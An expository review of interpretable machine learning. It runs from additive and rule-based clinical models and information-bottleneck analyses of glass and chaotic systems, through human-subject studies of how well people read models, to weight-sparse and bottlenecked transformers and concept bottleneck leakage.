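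*Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (2023) objects to editing the model at all. The training data show how likely patients are to survive with usual hospital care, but the hospital wanted to know how likely they are to survive at home. The original researchers had said openly that they were assuming the two would be similar for low-risk patients. Removing the asthma term corrects one visible failure of that assumption, but every other term still reflects survival with hospital care. I find this persuasive, because doctors noticed asthma when its effect had the wrong sign and would probably have accepted an effect with the right sign but half the correct size.

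Researchers can look for less obvious errors by first asking doctors to estimate risk themselves. In *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* (2019), clinicians estimated the risk of groups of patients defined by a model's rules, and the researchers compared their ranking with the actual death rates. The largest disagreements helped expose hidden causes. Among patients with a very low level of consciousness, for example, 19% of those on a breathing tube died, compared with 28% of those without one. But some disagreements came from the clinicians, who seem to have overestimated the danger of old age and underestimated that of high bilirubin. Researchers can therefore use disagreements to choose which rules to investigate, but they still have to find out whether the model or the clinicians are right.

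The distributed information bottleneck would probably not have revealed the problem with asthma. Its matrix would show that the model distinguishes patients with asthma from other patients, as a doctor would expect, but not that the model treats asthma as protective.

### Where a glass is about to give way

Murphy and Bassett's main scientific example is glass, whose particles are packed without a regular pattern. Slowly deforming a glass makes small groups of particles suddenly rearrange, and physicists want to know which features of the packing show where a rearrangement is about to happen.

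The data come from computer simulations of two-dimensional glasses with 10,000 particles of two sizes. For each rearrangement of particles, Murphy and Bassett took the neighbourhood of the particle where it began and a random neighbourhood from the same moment, so random guessing would be right half the time. They described each neighbourhood with 100 features, the densities of small and of large particles in 50 rings at increasing distances from the centre. There were 7,255 rearrangements in glass that had cooled gradually and 10,178 in glass that had cooled rapidly.

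| Information about all 100 densities | Accuracy, gradual cooling | Accuracy, rapid cooling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 71.8% | 69.5% |
| 20 bits | 91.3% | 85.4% |

Above 20 bits, the bottleneck was about as accurate as a support vector machine, which here is a weighted sum of the 100 densities with a cutoff. Physicists already use this sum to measure how likely a region is to rearrange, and call it *softness*. The bottleneck's network could combine the densities in any way, but it was not clearly more accurate. Murphy and Bassett accept that the relationship is essentially linear with these features, so an additive model loses very little.

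The bottleneck showed in more detail which information matters. In the gradually cooled glass, the single most useful bit came mostly from two densities, those of small and of large particles in the first sparse ring around the centre. The distinguishability matrices showed one cutoff for each density, below which the model treated all values as the same. For the rapidly cooled glass, the 20-bit model had several cutoffs for the density of small particles in the first crowded ring, so it was in effect counting the particles there. A weight in a linear formula can't show these cutoffs, because it applies equally to every change in density.

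Murphy and Bassett compared ordinary histograms of the densities at sites that did and didn't rearrange, and found that the cutoffs fell where the two groups separate.

The weights of the support vector machine, estimated Shapley values and the bottleneck all identified much the same rings as important. Earlier researchers had trained millions of support vector machines on different subsets of the densities to find the best combinations, while the bottleneck produced its whole series of models in a few hours. In their 2022 analysis, though, Murphy and Bassett found that the sparse rings were the most informative, whereas earlier work had favoured the crowded ones. In the same analysis, a single density gave nearly 85% accuracy for the gradually cooled glass. This is consistent with the figure of 71.8% for one bit, since a density can take many values and so carry more than one bit.

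This method's results depend on how the input is divided into features, so the most convincing check is to repeat it with different features. In the 2024 paper, Murphy and Bassett replaced the 100 densities with the positions and sizes of the 50 particles nearest the centre, and used a transformer to make the predictions. Although this version didn't define any rings, the model used the most information from particles in the sparse rings near the centre, and almost none about their direction from the centre.

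The models would be less useful for forecasting than their accuracy figures suggest. Half the test cases were places where a rearrangement began, but in the simulated glass each rearrangement begins at only one of 10,000 particles. The study used only neighbourhoods centred on small particles. If half the particles are small, and the 20-bit model errs equally often on sites where a rearrangement begins and sites where none does, it would raise about 435 false alarms for every rearrangement.

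The predictions also don't prove that a low or high density in the first ring causes a rearrangement, because something else about the packing could affect both. In a simulation, researchers could test this directly by moving a few particles to change that density, rerunning the deformation and seeing whether the rearrangement starts somewhere else. A hospital can't run a similar test because it can't change whether a patient has asthma.

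A successful case shows that a method can find something worth knowing, such as a dangerous error in a medical model or the few distances that matter in a glass, but it doesn't give a failure rate. Readers of the pneumonia model caught the asthma effect, but we don't know how many plausible errors they accepted. To estimate a failure rate, researchers would have to plant errors in many models and count how many of them readers find, or use the methods on more systems with known answers.

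### Chaos and brain signals

In *Machine-learning optimized measurements of chaotic dynamical systems via the information bottleneck*, Murphy and Bassett (2023) chose systems where part of the answer is known. One was the logistic map, which repeatedly replaces a number x with r·x·(1 − x). For some values of r the sequence is chaotic, so tiny differences between starting points grow large. Each step therefore reveals new information about the starting point, at a rate called the *metric entropy*.

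They used the bottleneck to find the best way to record each state of the system as one of two symbols, such as A for low values and B for high ones. For the three chaotic systems they studied, training on sequences of about ten states consistently produced records that captured at least 99% of the known rate. For two of the systems, the boundary between A and B was a slight variation on one that other researchers had published.

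The third system, the Ikeda map, had more than one good solution. Murphy and Bassett got visibly different boundaries when they changed which state the network had to predict or how quickly they relaxed the information limit. One closely resembled a published boundary, and the others were versions of it carried forward or backward in time, which in theory are just as good. The score therefore shows that a boundary works, but the boundary's exact shape depends partly on the training settings, which limits what a physicist can learn from it about the system.

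*Which bits went where?* (Murphy, Yin and Bassett, 2024) found a similar ambiguity when tracing information between signals over time. It measured *transfer entropy*, which is how much one signal's past helps to predict another signal's future, beyond what the second signal's own past provides. In one simulation, a third signal was the exclusive-or of two random signals, and a fourth copied the third one step later, so the same bit was available in two places. Half of the training runs located the bit in the third signal and half in the fourth. A researcher who trained the model only once would not have seen the alternative.

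They also applied the method to recordings of brain activity and behaviour in six mice. When they considered each behavioural signal separately, pupil size had the second-largest transfer entropy with a brain region that processes touch on the nose. When they combined pupil size with face and running-wheel movements, it contributed the least of the three, probably because the other two already contained most of the same information. Even a large transfer entropy indicates only a possible cause, since something unrecorded could have affected both the behaviour and the brain.

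## Experiments with people

Doctors caught the asthma effect in the pneumonia model because they could see it and knew it was absurd. Experiments can test how reliably people spot such problems, but "understanding a model" can mean several things. It can mean being able to *simulate* the model, for example by working out that Model B, the invented bike model with an interaction, predicts 450 rentals at 8 a.m. on a working day. It can also mean being able to find errors, for example by noticing that 450 is far too high for Christmas Day, which the data mistakenly list as a working day. Some people may feel sure they understand the model but be unable to do either.

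### Predicting what the model will say

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, measured all three in four experiments with preregistered hypotheses and 3,800 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with help from a linear regression. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and only some participants saw its coefficients. Everyone saw the same apartments, the same eight facts about each and the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

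The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. After 10 practice apartments, the participants with a model evaluated 12 new apartments. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price.

People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model guessed its predictions best, unsurprisingly, since they only had to add $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot to a constant. People who saw all eight coefficients did worst, behind even those who saw none. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, but the same pattern appeared in a second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high. A linear formula with eight terms is a very simple additive model, with no curves or pairwise terms. If people can't use one to anticipate predictions, they are unlikely to be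 able to do so with a dozen curves and some heat maps.

Rules may be easier to follow than sums, because a reader can skip the ones that don't apply. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, studied which features of a set of rules slow people down. They invented aliens whose tastes in food, or responses to medicines, followed rules such as "rainy and grumpy or calm → dairy or vegetables", so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants answered three kinds of question:

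- What would this alien accept?
- Would this particular meal or medicine suit it?
- Would the answer change if one fact about the alien changed?

The researchers ran six experiments, each with 150 people recruited from Mechanical Turk. They analysed data from only 367 of the 900 people, mostly because they excluded anyone who failed the practice questions. The results therefore describe people who can already use rules fairly well. The table shows how many seconds each change added to the time people took to answer correctly.

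| Change to the rules | Food | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more term in each rule's output | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more new concept | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Defining concepts by name on separate lines | 7.9 | 13.0 |
| One more repetition of each condition | 0.9 | 1.9 |

A "concept" is a combination of conditions that recurs in several rules. For example, "high-risk patient" could mean someone who is 60 or older and has hypertension, and later rules could use that phrase. The number of concepts and the separate definitions had statistically significant effects in both versions. Length had significant effects in only one, and repetition had no significant effect in either.

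I expected named concepts to help, as they do in most technical writing. Lage and colleagues were also surprised, and suggest that the definitions may have made the rules harder to scan. Their design may exaggerate how much harder additional concepts make the task, because participants had to work through every concept to reach the answer but could skip irrelevant lines. Still, the results matter for programs like CORELS, which apply the same penalty to every rule. A list of six plain rules may be quicker to use than a list of four that depends on two definitions.

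None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed, and they think any difficulty therefore led to longer response times. Accuracy did depend on the type of question. In the experiments on length, the odds of a correct answer were 76% lower (medicine) and 82% lower (food) when people had to say whether changing one fact would alter the result, rather than give the result itself. A patient asks the first type of question when she wants to know whether hypertension would change her sleep apnoea screening.

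Lage and colleagues also review older experiments that compared one format with another, and no single format was consistently best. In one experiment, people described a model's decisions faster and more accurately from unordered rules than from a rule list. In another, people preferred decision trees to tables when the subject was games. In a third, on credit scoring, people preferred tables and were more accurate with them.

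### Reading curves and heat maps

Additive models with pair terms require a different skill, reading plots. *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions* (Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues, 2020) tested this skill in 12 doctors from the anaesthesiology and intensive care department of a German university hospital. The model predicted deaths in intensive care from 34 features, which were the average and variability of 17 measurements over 48 hours. It had 34 curves and 34 heat maps. The researchers discarded the other 527 possible heat maps, which lowered the AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.850.

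Each doctor watched a ten-minute video and then studied eight of the plots (four curves and four heat maps). For each plot, they judged whether several statements were true, such as that a respiratory rate around 20 breaths per minute has the lowest risk. They were right 83% of the time. Random guessing would give 50%, so if the doctors guessed whenever they didn't know, they knew the answer about two thirds of the time.

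Hegselmann and colleagues conclude that doctors can interpret these models correctly. That seems fair for a single plot, but a full review would cover 68 plots. Each doctor judged 30 statements about eight plots and got about five wrong. At that rate, a doctor who reviewed the whole model would make more than 40 errors. The researchers found that complicated shapes, weak effects, outliers and ranges of uneven width made the plots harder to read, so the error rate would differ from model to model.

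People do much worse at answering questions about a feature's effect when they have to combine several plots. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects*, the 2026 paper that introduced CALM, reports a study of 25 people, 13 of whom called themselves advanced or expert in machine learning. All 25 answered multiple-choice questions about how the hour affects bike rentals, using either CALM's conditional curves or a pairwise model's main curve and heat maps.

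| | Conditional curves | Curve and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| How long until the prediction falls by 50 rentals? | 40% correct | 12% correct |
| The other question | 68% correct | 56% correct |
| Both questions, all participants | 54% correct | 34% correct |
| Both questions, advanced or expert participants | 65% correct | 31% correct |

Expertise didn't help people read the heat maps. But the comparison favours the conditional curves, as the paper acknowledges, because everyone saw them first and practised on a simple invented example, while the heat maps appeared only with the bike data. There were only two questions, so the results may also depend on which ones the researchers chose. Participants got nearly half the answers wrong even with the curves, so it seems safer to conclude that both formats are hard to use than to rely on the size of the gap.

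These scores aren't comparable with the doctors' 83%, because the doctors mostly judged statements about one plot at a time. To predict the effect of changing a feature in a pairwise model, a reader has to look up that feature's own curve and every heat map that includes it, then add the differences.

### Noticing when the model is wrong

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used the last two apartments in their first experiment to test whether people could catch an error. Both apartments had one bedroom. One had two bathrooms, and the other, which the researchers invented, had three. The model's predictions for both were much too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. An additional bathroom is worth less in a one-bedroom apartment, but the model had no interaction between bedrooms and bathrooms to account for this.

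People who could see the coefficients had enough information to spot the problem, but they did worse than people who saw a black box. For the three-bathroom apartment, their own estimates stayed closer to the model's inflated price. For the two-bathroom apartment, which had a real sale price, their estimates were less accurate. People with no model estimated that apartment's price more accurately than the groups that had a model. The second experiment gave the same results.

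Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested two possible explanations. The coefficients may have distracted people from the odd layout, or people may have anchored, meaning they stayed close to a number they already had in mind. People who saw the coefficients correctly guessed that the model would predict a high price, and that guess was still on the screen when they gave their own estimate. People with a black box wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so the guess on their screen was lower.

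The third experiment, with 1,000 new participants, changed the order. People estimated all the prices before they learned there was a model, then revised their estimates after seeing its predictions. This time, seeing the coefficients did not significantly affect how well they corrected the errors.

In the fourth experiment, 800 participants saw only the two-feature model and weren't asked to guess its predictions, which removed that source of anchoring. People who saw the coefficients again corrected the errors less. But when a message in red warned that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual, both groups corrected the errors more, and the difference between the groups was no longer significant. This supports the idea that the coefficients had drawn attention away from the apartment. The researchers call this information overload, but I think "distraction" is a better description,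 since the two-feature model displays only a few numbers.

They suggest asking people for their own estimate first, warning them about unusual cases, and hiding the coefficients until someone asks for them. Warnings require a separate system to recognise unusual cases, and that system may miss some. Having doctors write down their own risk estimate before seeing the model's also takes up some of the time the model was supposed to save.

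However, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the unusual apartments by reading the coefficients, which showed them that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms. They say that finding such a weakness in a black box would have been harder. So a readable model helped experts who were looking for faults before anyone used it, but it hindered laypeople who were checking one prediction at a time. The doctors who caught the asthma effect were also inspecting a model rather than using it to treat a patient, so these experiments don't contradict that case. They do count against the hope that users will catch errors as they arise.

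Even the result of a deliberate inspection depends on who does it. In a study by Hegselmann and colleagues, 12 doctors disagreed about which plots to leave out of a model. Half the plots went against medical knowledge, according to the team that selected them. The researchers had expected the doctors to disagree because the question leaves a lot of room for judgment. Two hospitals that each ask a different doctor to review the same model may therefore end up with different models.

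There was also no sign that readable models persuade people to rely on good predictions. For ordinary apartments, participants would have been more accurate if they had simply copied the model. But people with the clear two-feature model stayed no closer to its predictions than people with the eight-feature black box. The third experiment also measured the *weight of advice*, which is how far people move from their first estimate towards the model's prediction:

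|final estimate − first estimate| / |prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first estimates $1 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million gives the prediction a weight of 0.5. This weight didn't differ significantly between the two groups either. It also didn't change when the researchers labelled the black box "Human Expert".

### Feeling that one understands

In the first apartment experiment, people were 0.25 points more confident on a five-point scale in the clear two-feature model than in the eight-feature black box, but they did not follow the clear model's predictions any more closely. In the second experiment, the difference in confidence was smaller and no longer significant.

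The doctors in Hegselmann and colleagues' study rated how certain they were that they understood each plot. Their median answer was "certain", the second-highest of seven levels, although they misjudged about one statement in six. A doctor can reasonably be certain about a plot as a whole and still get a few details wrong. But a doctor who feels certain has little reason to check again, and a mistake could concern the range of values that matters for the next patient.

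In experiments by Lage and colleagues, people rated rules as easier to use when they could answer quickly. The researchers point out that participants also earned more per hour by finishing sooner, so the ratings may partly reflect pay. Their paper also mentions a study in which very detailed explanations from a clinical system increased doctors' trust but made them rely on it too much. Short explanations, or none, prevented overreliance but reduced trust.

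People's impressions can still be useful for comparing designs. Participants in the CALM study found the conditional curves easier to use than the heat maps, felt more confident with them, and answered more accurately. But they gave many wrong answers even with the curves, so a developer who asks only which design people prefer could pick the better one and still overestimate how well people understand it.

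### Can people read a distinguishability matrix?

All of these experiments concern structural restrictions. Murphy and Bassett tested the distributed information bottleneck on data sets but didn't measure how well anyone understood the results. They claim that adding detail gradually, starting from a budget of a few bits, lets people with limited working memory understand a complicated relationship. They also warn that the matrices are "vulnerable to over-interpretation", since readers may mistake a soft grouping for a hard one or infer effects that a matrix doesn't show.

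An experiment on this would need questions that the matrices can't answer, which the studies above didn't include. If every question has a definite answer, people who read too much into a matrix may seem to understand it. Here are some possible questions, based on the invented seasons and the bike data.

| Question | Correct answer | What a wrong answer would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Two hours have an overlap of exactly 1. Would swapping them change the average prediction? | No | The reader can't use the matrix's one firm guarantee |
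| In the soft grouping, can the model tell autumn from winter? | Sometimes | The reader sees separate groups where there are none |
| The model separates working days from days off. Do working days increase rentals? | The matrix doesn't show this | The reader has inferred a direction from a distinction |
| The model uses no information from the actual temperature. Is warmth irrelevant to rentals? | Not necessarily, since the apparent temperature may supply it | The reader confuses an unused column with an irrelevant fact |

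The researchers should also ask how confident people are in each answer. High confidence in a direction that the matrix doesn't show would be direct evidence of the over-interpretation that Murphy and Bassett fear.

An experiment could isolate the effect of the matrices by giving everyone the same model and predictions but showing the matrices to only some people. Comparing the matrices with additive curves is harder because it involves a different model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues solved a similar problem by choosing ordinary apartments for which their two models' rounded predictions agreed, and that approach would work here.

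To test whether people notice errors, an experiment would have to include some deliberately. A matrix could reveal that a model separates patients by their record number, but not that it treats asthma as protective. People should therefore catch the first error more often with the matrices than without them. If the matrices also made people more willing to accept the prediction for a patient with asthma, the matrices would do the same kind of harm as the apartment coefficients.

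The claim about gradual detail needs a separate comparison. One group could see the matrices for 2, 4 and 8 bits in order, while a second spent the same time on the 8-bit matrices alone. A third group could see the matrices together with additive curves for the most important features, the kind of combination that Murphy and Bassett recommend. The results for the eight-coefficient model are a reason to check whether adding the curves helps or hinders.

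## The same choice inside transformers

The bike and hospital models all used tables, where each column has a fixed meaning. Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026) note in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures* that any two columns of a table can swap places without losing information. A table therefore has no spatial or sequential structure to exploit, and models that treat each feature separately remain competitive. Photographs and sentences do have such structure. If a photograph of a bird shifts by one pixel, it still shows the same bird, but almost every feature changes. The pixel in row 40, column 60 is bright in some pictures of birds and dark in others, so a curve for its brightness would be nearly flat and almost no use to a reader. Researchers who want a readable model of images or text therefore restrict the parts inside the network instead.

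Most of this work concerns transformers. A transformer divides its input into pieces, which are fragments of text called tokens or square patches of an image. For each piece, it keeps a list of numbers called the *residual stream*. *Attention heads* move information between pieces. For each piece, a head calculates how much weight to give the other pieces and adds a weighted summary of them to that piece's stream. Between rounds of attention, layers of ordinary neurons process each piece separately and add their results to its stream.

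### Transformers with few connections

In an ordinary network, each neuron is connected to thousands of others, and most neurons seem to have several unrelated functions. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes an alternative with many more neurons but only a few dozen connections for each. The technical paper, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), applies this structural restriction to language models trained on Python code. A connection's strength is its *weight*, and a weight of zero means no connection. Each training step works like this:

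1. Adjust all the weights in the usual way.
2. In each table of weights, keep the largest ones, whether positive or negative, and set the rest to zero.

The share of weights kept in step 2 starts at 100% and normally falls to its final level over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, that level is about one in 1,000. Because step 1 adjusts every weight, a removed connection can come back if it becomes useful.

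To measure how readable the models are, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model chooses between two ways of continuing a piece of code. In one, it must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they looked for the smallest *circuit*, or part of the network that can do the task alone. A search program removed as many neurons and other individual values in the network as it could, by freezing each at its average, while keeping the error at a target level, usually one corresponding to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. They then counted the connections left in each circuit and averaged the counts over the tasks.

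Circuits in the sparse model were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary dense model that predicted code equally well. Deleting only a task's circuit severely damaged performance on that task.

The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. A person can check each step, as a doctor can check a rule list.

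Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and a high average indicates a list inside a list. In an invented example, two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, while one gives 0.1. Two open brackets among 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. Gao and colleagues tested long lists on the whole model and found that it did make this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. This is stronger evidence for their explanation than the circuit's small size, because they used the explanation to predict an error they had not yet seen.

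The researchers chose three circuits that looked simple and examined them by hand, taking about a day on each. They could not fully disentangle the circuit that tracks a variable's type.

The trade-off between capability and readability depends on the size of the model. When Gao and colleagues fixed the total number of weights, setting more of them to zero gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. When they fixed the number of nonzero weights, a larger network gave both smaller circuits and better predictions. A million connections average 100 per neuron in a network of 10,000 neurons but 25 in a network of 40,000, which also offers more choice about where to put them. However, they had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

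### When a small circuit is the wrong one

An additive model's curves are the model itself, but a sparse transformer still has far too many connections to read. Someone has to extract a circuit from it after training, and that circuit can be wrong in the same way as other post-hoc explanations.

Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work with models trained on simple stories. The sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, and on the third the advantage was less consistent. Drori then ran the search program on a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The program found a circuit of about 30 neurons and other single numbers that did this with over 95% accuracy. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10. A search through so many parts can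 evidently assemble a circuit for something the model never learned to do.

Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". When one name is male and the other female, a circuit can get this right by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. Drori extracted circuits using only such mixed-gender sentences, then tried them on sentences with two names of the same gender. The full model was still right 81% of the time, so it must have been using the first name, but many of the extracted circuits were almost always wrong.

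Drori mostly deleted parts by setting them to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages. Setting parts to zero gives smaller circuits, but Drori suspects that averages would have been more faithful. With averages, even the circuit for choosing between "he" and "she" needed about 100 parts. Drori blames the search program and draws no conclusion about whether sparse training is worthwhile.

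Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, study single weights in the full model rather than extracting circuits. They set one weight to zero, find the places in a text where the model's predictions change most, and ask a language model to write a short rule describing those places. For example, one weight mattered near words such as "called" and "shouted". They then test the rule on new text. A rule passes if restoring the weight only where the rule applies undoes at least 75% of the damage, restoring it everywhere else undoes no more than 25%, and the rule applies to no more than half of the text.

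| Model | Share of weights that are nonzero | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' Python model | About 1% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse story model | About 2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense story model | All | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a small public language model | All | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps, and this result doesn't depend on the search program that Drori criticised. But about 85% of the nonzero weights sampled from the best model had no reliable short description. The rules also describe only when a weight matters and don't explain what it does.

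### Limiting the active neurons instead

A transformer can also keep all its connections but use only a few neurons at a time. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on short children's stories. Each layer has 8,192 neurons, and for each token the model keeps the eight most active and sets the others to zero.

To measure readability, a language model described what activates a neuron, then used only that description to sort 20 new examples into active and silent ones. It was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in a dense model that predicted the stories equally well. Guessing would give 50%. One neuron responded to loud noises, and another to the moral at the end of a story.

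The dense model needed an eighth as many neurons per layer. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models of different widths and found that, on average, a model must be about 2.3 times as wide to stay as accurate when its active neurons are reduced from 64 to eight. They suggest that language models may be able to be readable without predicting less well, but the evidence so far comes from five-layer models trained on children's stories.

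For most predictions they examined, they also found a circuit, with a median size of 12 neurons, that nearly reproduced the model's probability. They chose each circuit by searching for the neurons that best restored a single prediction when all others were set to zero, so Drori's objection could apply here too.

The model can also be used to test post-hoc methods. Researchers often try to describe a dense layer as a large set of hidden units, only a few of which are active at once. This model actually has such units, so Korznikov and colleagues could compare them with the units each method recovered. A *sparse autoencoder*, which learns from a layer's outputs alone, recovered what each neuron adds to the stream with an average similarity of 0.465, where 1 is perfect. A *transcoder*, which learns to turn the layer's inputs into its outputs, reached 0.709. The researchers had given both methods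 the correct number of units and the correct number active at once, which nobody would know for an ordinary model.

### A bottleneck on every attention head

*From independent patches to coordinated attention* (Murphy, 2026) restricts information instead of connections. Kieran Murphy, one of the two researchers behind the distributed information bottleneck for tables, used a small vision transformer with 12 layers of three attention heads each to classify photographs into 100 categories from ImageNet, a standard image collection. The output of each of the 36 heads passes through its own noisy bottleneck before it is added to a patch's stream. Training applies the same variational penalty as the tabular method to the total information sent through the bottlenecks.

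Attention is the only way for patches to exchange information. Without it, the network processes each patch separately and averages the patches' predictions. Within a single photograph, these predictions were often spread across the equivalent of more than 50 categories. Their average was still right 69.2% of the time, nine percentage points below the unmodified transformer's 78.2%.

Allowing about 1 nat (1.44 bits) of communication for every ten patches raised accuracy by one or two points, and about 1 nat per patch added roughly two more. After that, each further gain required a larger increase in information. With no penalty on information, the model came within about a point of the unmodified transformer's accuracy, so the bottlenecks seem to reduce accuracy slightly even then.

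Under the tightest limit that Murphy analysed in detail, only one of the 36 heads sent anything, and 99% of patches received less than half a nat from it. Its message was effectively a single number. Looking at the patches that received the strongest negative messages, Murphy noticed that they belonged to repeated patterns, and tested this reading as follows:

1. Take 1,024 photographs and choose one patch at random in each.
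2. Paste copies of that patch over 4, 16 or 64 other places in the photograph.
3. Run the altered photograph through the model and see how the head's message to the original patch changes.

The more copies there were, the more negative the message became, for many different starting patches. But in a model with a looser limit and four active heads, Murphy tested two of the heads, and only one responded consistently to the copies.

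The finding also held up when Murphy repeated the training from different random starts. All three models trained under the tightest limit had an active head that seemed to respond to repetition, and these heads' messages carried much the same information. When Murphy and colleagues traced information between simulated signals, however, different runs found the same bit in different places.

The test shows what changes the message, but not how the rest of the network uses it or why information about repetition helps identify a bird or a boat. The layers that process each patch separately have no information limit. They account for the 69.2%, and they are as hard to interpret as in any other network.

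The budget is also less informative here than for a table. Unlike an encoder for a single feature, a head combines information from many patches before the bottleneck, so the budget measures how much information reached a patch but not where it came from. The single bottleneck on Model B, the invented bike model with an interaction, had the same problem. A map of the weight the head gave each patch is only an indication of the source.

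### Concepts that carry more than their names

*Concept bottleneck models* combine a structural restriction with an attempt to limit information. One network takes a photograph of a bird and scores human-named concepts, such as "red wings" or "curved beak". A second network receives only those scores and predicts the species. If the score for "red wings" is wrong, a birdwatcher can correct it and see whether the prediction changes.

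The names are reliable only if the scores carry no other information. A yes-or-no concept can carry at most 1 bit, but a score with three decimal places can carry about 10. If the two networks train together, the first could learn to score red wings as 0.91 for cardinals and 0.93 for tanagers, and the second could learn to tell the species apart by the last digit. This is called *leakage*. A birdwatcher who corrects 0.93 to 1 would erase this code, so a sensible correction might make the prediction worse. Learned feature selectors similarly encoded a digit's identity in the position of a pixel.

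Rounding the scores to yes or no reduces the room for leakage but doesn't eliminate it. For example, the first network could mark a concept wrongly for one species, and the second could use that error to identify the species.

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty during training for the information that the concept scores contain about the photograph. The paper tries two ways of calculating the penalty, one using a bound and the other estimating the information directly. Other parts of the training objective keep the scores accurate and useful for predicting the category. The table shows the percentage of photographs that one common type of concept model classified correctly, with and without the penalty. CUB contains photographs of birds, AwA2 of animals, and aPY of animals and everyday objects.

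| | CUB | AwA2 | aPY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black box, no concepts | 91.9 | 89.3 | 86.6 |
| Concept model | 70.8 | 87.6 | 79.7 |
| With the penalty, using a bound | 72.7 | 87.8 | 85.0 |
| With the penalty, using an estimate | 72.6 | 87.4 | 86.0 |

Across seven types of concept model, the penalty improved accuracy in all 14 comparisons on CUB. On AwA2 it improved accuracy in six comparisons, reduced it in seven and made no difference in one, so the abstract's claim that the penalized models "consistently outperform" the originals is too strong. Most of the AwA2 changes were under one percentage point.

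The accuracy gains on CUB and aPY suggest that much of what the penalty removed was noise that the original models had overfitted, since removing leaked information that helped the predictions should have made them worse. Accuracy can't show whether the remaining scores measure the concepts they are named after, because a leaking model can be accurate too. Galliamov and colleagues also report substantially less leakage and more predictable effects when people correct the concepts, and these results matter more for interpretability than the accuracy figures.

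The accuracy lost by using concepts depends heavily on the data. On AwA2, the best concept model was less than a percentage point behind the black box, but on CUB the best reached only 77.8%, about 14 points behind. About 4% of its concept scores were wrong, and telling similar birds apart may depend on one of those concepts. The concept list may also omit something the black box uses.

### How far the readable models are from the capable ones

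These experiments used different data and different measures of readability, so their results don't show which restriction is better. Gao and colleagues' best circuits show how a few signals combine to produce an answer. Murphy's bottlenecks show which heads communicate and how much, but finding out what one message meant took a separate experiment. The two restrictions differed in the same way on tabular data.

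Both kinds of transformer are easiest to interpret when they are least capable. The vision transformer with one active head is near the bottom of a nine-point accuracy range. Under a looser limit, all 36 heads send messages and have more varied functions, and Murphy says a single head becomes harder to interpret. Murphy acknowledges a wide gap between the models with a handful of active heads and those that approach normal accuracy. Even the unmodified version is a small network that distinguishes only 100 categories.

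The main obstacle for weight-sparse models is that they take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls this a "terrible cost", accepted because weight sparsity guarantees that most parts of the model don't interact. Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely ever to match the most advanced systems. They hope to reach the level of GPT-3, a language model from 2020 with 175 billion weights. Sparse models already become difficult to read at tens of millions of nonzero weights, thousands of times fewer than GPT-3 has. OpenAI also says that large parts of the existing sparse models remain uninterpreted.

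One way to avoid this drawback is to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with a translator between them at every layer. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark from double to single and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar change on another task had a weaker effect. The dense model had only four layers, and the researchers call the results preliminary.

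For a much larger model, they suggest training the sparse partner only on a narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception or refusing requests. This would need less computation than explaining everything the model does, but the explanation would cover only that behaviour. Someone would still have to check that the dense model works the same way as its sparse partner.
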